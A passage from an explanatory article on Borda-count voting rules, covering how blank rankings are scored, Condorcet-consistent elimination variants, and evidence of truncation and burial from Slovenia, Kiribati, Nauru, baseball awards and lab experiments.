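This matters for how a law defines "total votes". If the law counts only the votes a candidate receives in two-way contests, the scores on partial ballots are those of pessimistic Borda. Adding half a vote for each contest in which a ballot ranks neither candidate produces averaged scores and restores the guarantee.

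If there is no Condorcet winner, the rules can disagree completely. In Oakland's 2022 school board race, Mike Hutchinson beats Nick Resnick by 256 votes, Resnick beats Pecolia Manigo by 599, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 48. Applying each rule to the published ballots gives these winners.

| Rule | Pessimistic | Averaged | MBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Resnick | Resnick | Hutchinson |
| Black | Resnick | Resnick | Hutchinson |
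| Nanson | Resnick | Hutchinson | Manigo |
| Baldwin | Hutchinson | Hutchinson | Manigo |

Manigo wins in two cases because MBC scoring puts Resnick last, which eliminates him and leaves her facing the one rival she can beat. An authority that adopts any of these rules therefore has to specify how to treat blanks, even though the choice will seldom affect the result.

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy found that instant runoff and Condorcet methods chose the same winner in the great majority of real elections. It concluded that the choice between them makes little practical difference and that instant runoff is easier to administer. However, a body that already uses Borda can switch to Black's rule or an elimination rule and keep the same ballots and much of the same arithmetic.

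### Manipulating the repaired rules

No rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is immune to truncation, so the repaired rules are all open to it to some degree. Kamwa calculated how often truncation would be possible in three-candidate elections, using the same model as for the one-round scales.

| Rule | Pessimistic | Averaged | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 37.1% | 17.8% | 0 |
| Nanson | 12.2% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
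| Baldwin | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |

An authority needs averaged scores for the Condorcet guarantee. With these scores, both elimination rules can be manipulated by truncation less than a third as often as Borda can, and neither is much better than the other.

Optimistic scoring no longer gives complete protection, because truncation can now change who drops out. Suppose Z would drop out first and X would then beat Y. If voters who rank Y, X, Z cast bullet votes for Y, optimistic scoring raises Z's score and leaves X's unchanged. Z may then overtake X, so that X drops out and Y faces Z in the final round.

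Burial also becomes harder. In Green-Armytage's example, Nanson's rule removes B only if at least 48 of A's 49 supporters rank B last, since that brings B down to the average of 100 points. Under Baldwin's rule, all 49 must rank B last, and either 21 or 22 of them must also put C first. If 19 or fewer put C first, C drops out before B, and B wins. If 24 or more do, A drops out first, and C beats B by 52 to 48. If 20 or 23 do, two candidates tie for last place in the first round. Goto and Nakada cite earlier work showing that in three-candidate elections both elimination rules are less open to manipulation than one-round scales, and that planning a manipulation is NP-hard in general.

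Every one-round Borda variant is monotonic, meaning that moving the winner up on some ballots never makes that candidate lose. Baldwin's rule lacks this guarantee because it eliminates candidates, and Oakland's ballots show how it can fail. With averaged scores, Manigo drops out and Hutchinson beats Resnick. If 448 of the 3,095 voters who ranked Resnick first and Hutchinson second had moved Hutchinson to the top, Resnick's balance would have fallen from 343 to −553, just below Manigo's −551, and Resnick would have dropped out instead. Manigo would then have beaten Hutchinson by 48 votes, the same head-to-head margin as on the actual ballots.

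Nanson's rule would still have elected Hutchinson, because Resnick and Manigo would both have scored below the average. With three candidates, the rule cannot fail this way, because moving the winner up cannot lift a rival back above the average. It can fail with four or more, because removing an extra candidate in one round changes the scores in the next. Black's rule avoids the problem with any number of candidates, because moving a candidate up a ballot never improves a rival's result against anyone.

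## What voters did where these rules were used

The checks for truncation, compromise and burial show how voters could have changed a result, but most of the ballots checked come from instant-runoff elections. A few bodies have used Borda rules for real decisions, and their records give some idea of how people vote under those rules.

| Where | Scoring | Evidence about voters |
|---|---|---|
| French Academy, early 1800s | Unclear for short lists | A second-hand report of truncation |
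| Slovenia's two minority seats, until 2021 | Full points for a first place; blanks 0 or 1 | Official point totals, but no individual ballots |
| Kiribati's presidential nominations, until 2002 | 4, 3, 2, 1 for four names | Full vote table for 1991 |
| Nauru's parliament, since 1971 | Dowdall, with every candidate ranked | Almost none |
| Irish Green Party | MBC | None on how many candidates members rank |
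| Baseball's award votes | 14, 9, 8, ..., 1 for ten names | Published totals |

### The French Academy

The French Academy of Sciences, of which Borda was a member, used his method for its elections for a time in the early 1800s, according to Reilly's *Social Choice in the South Seas* (2002). One reason given for dropping it was that members had learned to manipulate the count "by truncating their lists", a phrase *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* quotes from a history by McLean and Urken. Borda reportedly replied that his scheme was meant only for honest men.

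This evidence is thin because it includes no ballots, no count of the members who truncated, and no record of whether truncation changed a result. But it does bear on the dispute over what Borda intended. Truncation never helps under the MBC, so if members did gain by shortening their lists, the Academy cannot have been using the MBC. Either Borda's design was not the MBC, as McLean holds, or the Academy departed from his design.

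### How Slovenia scored a short ballot

Slovenia used the Borda count to fill the parliamentary seats reserved for its Italian and Hungarian minorities. Each community had two or three rival interest groups, and the count was meant to favour a candidate acceptable to all of them. Kamwa describes the scoring rule as pessimistic Borda, but others call it the MBC.

In the State Election Commission's English translation, the *National Assembly Elections Act* gave a first place as many points as there were candidates on the ballot paper, however many the voter ranked, which rules out the MBC. Each later place was worth one point less, down to 1 for last place. Only one candidate stood for the Italian seat in 2014, so each valid ballot was worth 1 point, and the Commission recorded 692 points from 692 valid ballots.

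The act had no rule for how many points an unranked candidate should get. Its clause on invalid ballots appears to cover only blank ones, because the Slovenian text published by the State Election Commission (2021) uses *neizpolnjena*, which means "not filled in". The translation has "incomplete ballot papers", which seems to forbid partial ballots as well.

Election officials normally gave unranked candidates 0 points, which makes the rule BCU. In 2008 they gave them 1 point, the same as last place, which makes the rule pessimistic Borda with a point added to every score. This can be checked against the official totals for that year. Five candidates stood for each seat, so the total points on a ballot depended on how many the voter ranked.

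| Candidates ranked | Total if blanks earn 0 | Total if blanks earn 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |

The State Election Commission's *National communities* results for 2008 show 15,137 points from 1,337 valid ballots for the Italian seat and 41,916 from 3,699 for the Hungarian seat. Both average 11.3 points per ballot. For that average, at least 63% of voters must have ranked a second candidate if blanks earned 0, or at least 39% if blanks earned 1. The usual estimate is that about 42% of voters in these elections did so. If that holds for 2008, blanks must have earned 1.

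Slovenia therefore moved between two rules without changing its law. The rules differ by only a point for each unranked candidate, but as the San Leandro recount showed, that can reverse the result of a close contest.

### Why so many Slovenian voters stopped at one name

If 42% of voters ranked a second candidate, the other 58% cast bullet votes. To produce the official 2008 totals, the ballots that ranked at least two candidates must have averaged about 14.5 points out of 15, so the voters who cast them mostly ranked nearly everyone.

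The 58% who cast bullet votes in Slovenia were not necessarily voting strategically, even though a bullet vote is the best way to help a favourite under either of the country's scoring methods. Many people also name only one candidate under instant runoff, where doing so gains them nothing. Slovenia's share is higher than the average that Calia and colleagues found, but well within the ordinary range. Minority voters also had a second ballot paper, for the general election, on which they could choose only one candidate. Some may have filled in both papers the same way out of habit.

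The bullet votes gave the scoring rule a lot of influence over the result. Roberto Battelli won the Italian seat in 2008 by 560 points over Aurelio Juri. Under the MBC, each bullet vote for either man would have put him 1 point ahead of the other instead of 4. If Battelli had at least 187 more bullet votes than Juri, and rescoring the other partial ballots would not have changed the margin between them, Juri would have finished ahead of Battelli under the MBC.

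### Slovenia gives up the count

In February 2021, Slovenia's parliament replaced Borda with a single-round vote in which the candidate with the most votes wins. The government's page *Elections to the National Assembly* (GOV.SI) gives the complexity of the old system as the reason.

That complexity doesn't show up in the share of invalid ballots. In 2008, 117 of the 5,153 ballots for the two seats were invalid (2.3%). In the first general election after the change, the State Election Commission's *Zapisnik o ugotoviti izida volitev poslancev v Državni zbor* (2022) recorded 125 invalid ballots out of 5,501 (also 2.3%). But this comparison misses any voters who didn't understand the ranking and marked only one name, because the old law treated a ballot as valid if the voter's choice was clear.

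The two elections cannot show how Borda affected who stood, either. The number of candidates fell from ten in 2008 to five in 2022, but the 2021 reform also made it harder to get on the ballot. The OSCE, which monitors elections in Europe, noted that minority candidates now needed signatures from 1.5% of voters instead of from 30 people.

### Kiribati's pact of 1991

The clearest case of manipulation comes from Kiribati, a Pacific island state whose parliament used a Borda count to choose presidential candidates. Each member ranked four nominees, however many there were, and gave them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The four with the highest totals then stood in a national plurality election.

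In 1991 Kiribati's first president, Ieremia Tabai, had reached his term limit, and eight people sought nomination. Reilly reproduces the vote from a study by Howard Van Trease.

| Candidate | Group | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Ballots naming them | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teannaki | Government | 16 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 28 | 78 |
| Teiwaki | Waaki ae Boou | 12 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 28 | 69 |
| Boanareke | Government | 0 | 14 | 13 | 0 | 27 | 68 |
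| Tinga | Waaki ae Boou | 0 | 11 | 13 | 4 | 28 | 63 |
| Tito | Opposition | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 53 |
| Bamatang | Opposition | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 32 |
| Teitiniman | Reitan Kiribati | 0 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 12 | 25 |
| Tentoa | Reitan Kiribati | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 | 22 |

The government and the Waaki ae Boou, a group of independents, had agreed to exchange preferences to nominate Teatao Teannaki and Roniti Teiwaki and keep out Teburoro Tito and Tewareka Tentoa, two of the country's more popular politicians. The plan succeeded. The other two nominees, Boanareke Boanareke and Beniamina Tinga, went home to their islands and did not campaign. Together they won less than 10% of the national vote, and Teannaki became president.

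In the table, each of the four nominees appears on 27 or 28 of the 41 ballots, and 28 members put either Teannaki or Teiwaki first. Under the pact, most of these members seem to have put their own leader first, the two dummy candidates second and third, and their ally's leader fourth. Teannaki and Teiwaki had enough first places to be safe, so their supporters could give the second- and third-place scores to the dummies.

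The losing side seems to have tried something similar. Tito received ten first places, Matakite Bamatang nine second places, Tabwea Teitiniman eleven third places and Tentoa ten fourth places. These totals are consistent with about ten members ranking Tito first, two weaker candidates in the middle and Tentoa, a possible ally, last. Reilly does not discuss this pattern, and the totals alone can't prove an agreement. If there was one, it failed because only 13 members put Tito or Tentoa first.

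Kamwa lists Kiribati as another case of pessimistic Borda, but the label matters little for this vote because the MBC would have given the same scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each column of the table adds up to 41, so every ballot was filled up to the cap. The MBC's protection against truncation did not help, because the members were burying their rivals.

### Would another scale have stopped the pact?

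A bloc of at least 26 of the 41 members of parliament (63%) could always have taken all four nominations. If b members name the same four people and vary the order, they can give each of them 2.5b points. Any other candidate can get at most 4 points from each of the remaining 41−b members, and 2.5b exceeds 4(41−b) once b reaches 26.

Dowdall scoring would have made this harder. On the same ballots, it gives Teannaki 19.3 points, Teiwaki 16.6, Tito 12.2, Boanareke 11.3 and Tinga 10.8, so Tito takes Tinga's place. The dummies do worse because no one ranked them first, and Dowdall gives much less for second and third places.

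The pact's 28 members would probably have adapted if they had known that Dowdall scoring would be used. They could still have guaranteed all four nominations, but only by ranking the dummies first on some ballots in place of their own leaders, which is harder to ask of a politician than giving them second or third. Under the actual rule, second and third places alone could have given each dummy 70 points, while 13 opponents could give Tito no more than 52.

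The result also depended on the members choosing four candidates. If they had been choosing one, the same ballots would have elected Teannaki, who also had the most first-place votes. Kiribati is therefore good evidence that a small, organised group will use burial when it can, but it doesn't show how often burial would change a single-winner election. Parliament dropped the method in 2002.

### Nauru, where nobody can truncate

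Nauru has elected its parliament by the Dowdall rule since 1971. Desmond Dowdall, the Secretary for Justice, proposed it as a simpler alternative to the system of vote transfers that the country had inherited from Australia. (The ACE Encyclopaedia's *Borda Count (BC)* calls it a "modified Borda Count", though it is not the MBC.)

Voting is compulsory, and a ballot is valid only if it ranks every candidate. Voters therefore cannot truncate their ballots, and the treatment of blanks doesn't matter, but voters must rank people they may know or care little about. Because the scale is steep, filling in the lower half of the ballot at random has little effect on the result. In a field of ten, the gap between sixth and tenth place is 7% of the gap between first and last, compared with 44% under ordinary Borda.

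Compulsory ranking does nothing to prevent compromise or burial. Reilly found no evidence that strategic voting had done serious harm in Nauru, but added that there was "precious little evidence for its absence, either". Nobody had studied the country's electoral politics systematically, and his article includes no ballot data from its elections.

Reilly argues that manipulation is unlikely in a mass election because voters would need a lot of information and have to act together. Nauru is a weak test of that argument because, at the time of his study, most constituencies had only a few hundred voters, and family, tribe and religion strongly influenced how they voted. People in such a community may find it easier than voters in a large city to learn one another's intentions and agree on a plan.

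Comparing Nauru with Kiribati gives very little support to the suggestion, made in some accounts, that the Dowdall scale resists manipulation better. The arithmetic of the 1991 vote gives it some support. Nauru's voters are members of the public who rank every candidate for two or four seats, in a country without formal parties. Kiribati's voters were 41 politicians in organised groups, who each ranked four names out of eight. Any of these differences could explain why only one of the two countries has a documented pact.

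The same problem affects Reilly's tentative suggestion that Nauru's long democratic record supports the view that Borda rules favour moderates. Nauru is also tiny, and it had 16 changes of government between 1968 and 2000, most of them through shifting alliances in parliament. Its voting rule may have had little to do with either its democratic record or its frequent changes of government.

### Do people rank more candidates under the MBC?

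The MBC is supposed to encourage voters to rank more candidates. The Irish Green Party has used it to choose its chair, according to *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting*, or its leader, according to Kamwa. Neither source reports how many candidates the members ranked, and without something to compare it with, even a high number would be weak evidence that the MBC encouraged them to rank more.

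Irish public elections offer a rough baseline because they use the single transferable vote, under which a lower preference cannot hurt a higher one. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* gives figures for two constituencies.

| Constituency | Candidates | Voters | Mean number ranked | Ranked everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dublin North | 12 | 43,941 | 4.98 | 8.3% |
| Dublin West | 9 | 29,988 | 4.42 | 12.7% |

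(It dates these elections to 1992, but the Dublin North figures match the 2002 data that Ayadi and colleagues used. Their 3,662 ballots are 8.3% of the total, so they were probably the complete ones, cast by an unusually thorough group of voters.)

Even a much higher figure among Green Party members would not settle the question, because party members know their candidates better than the public does and usually have fewer to rank in an internal election. Emerson's public consultations are also weak evidence, because participants in an exercise promoting the MBC are likely to hear why they should rank every option. A fair test would give similar groups the same options, telling one group that the count was pessimistic and the other that it was the MBC.

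### The two writers who left out Pedro Martínez

When there are few voters, a single omission can hurt a candidate badly, as baseball's award votes show. In 1999, 28 writers each ranked ten players for the American League's Most Valuable Player award. Iván Rodríguez won with 252 points to Pedro Martínez's 239, although Martínez had eight first-place votes and Rodríguez had seven. Two writers had left Martínez off their ballots.

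He needed 14 more points to win. Fourth place on both ballots (7 points each) or first place on one (14 points) would have been enough. He averaged 9.2 points on the other 26 ballots, slightly more than second place is worth, so he would almost certainly have won the award if both voters had ranked him.

Baseball's 4 extra points for a first place had already helped Martínez. On a plain 10, 9, ..., 1 scale, Rodríguez would have led 224 to 207, and Martínez would have needed second place on both of the ballots that left him off to overtake Rodríguez.

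The ballots look like burial, but they may have been sincere. Martínez was a pitcher, and some writers believe the award should go to players who appear every day. A voter who holds that view can submit the same list as one who wants to hurt a strong rival's chances, so the ballot alone doesn't reveal the motive. In Kiribati, the pact gave observers a reason to call the votes strategic.

### Borda elections in the laboratory

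Experiments avoid this difficulty by paying participants according to who wins, so researchers know what each voter wants. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues (1996) used this method in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* to compare Borda with plurality and approval voting, where voters may support as many candidates as they like. They based the preferences on Borda's argument against plurality. In each group of 14 voters, eight were divided equally between two similar candidates, and six preferred a third, whom the eight liked least.

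The third candidate was the Condorcet loser but occasionally won under each of the three rules. Plurality elections tended to become two-candidate contests, while Borda and approval voting often produced close three-way races. Most participants' votes made strategic sense given how the others were voting, and by the end of a series of elections each group had largely settled into one pattern.

A Borda count of sincere, complete ballots can never elect a Condorcet loser, so some voters must have misrepresented their preferences when it happened. Burial by a few voters can be enough. Suppose ballots give 2, 1 and 0 points, and a majority splits evenly between two similar candidates and likes a third least. On sincere ballots, the third candidate gets 12 points from six supporters, and the other two get 15 each if those six voters divide their second places equally. If two supporters of one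 similar candidate and one supporter of the other bury their rival by ranking the third candidate second, the third candidate wins with 15 points to the others' 14 and 13.
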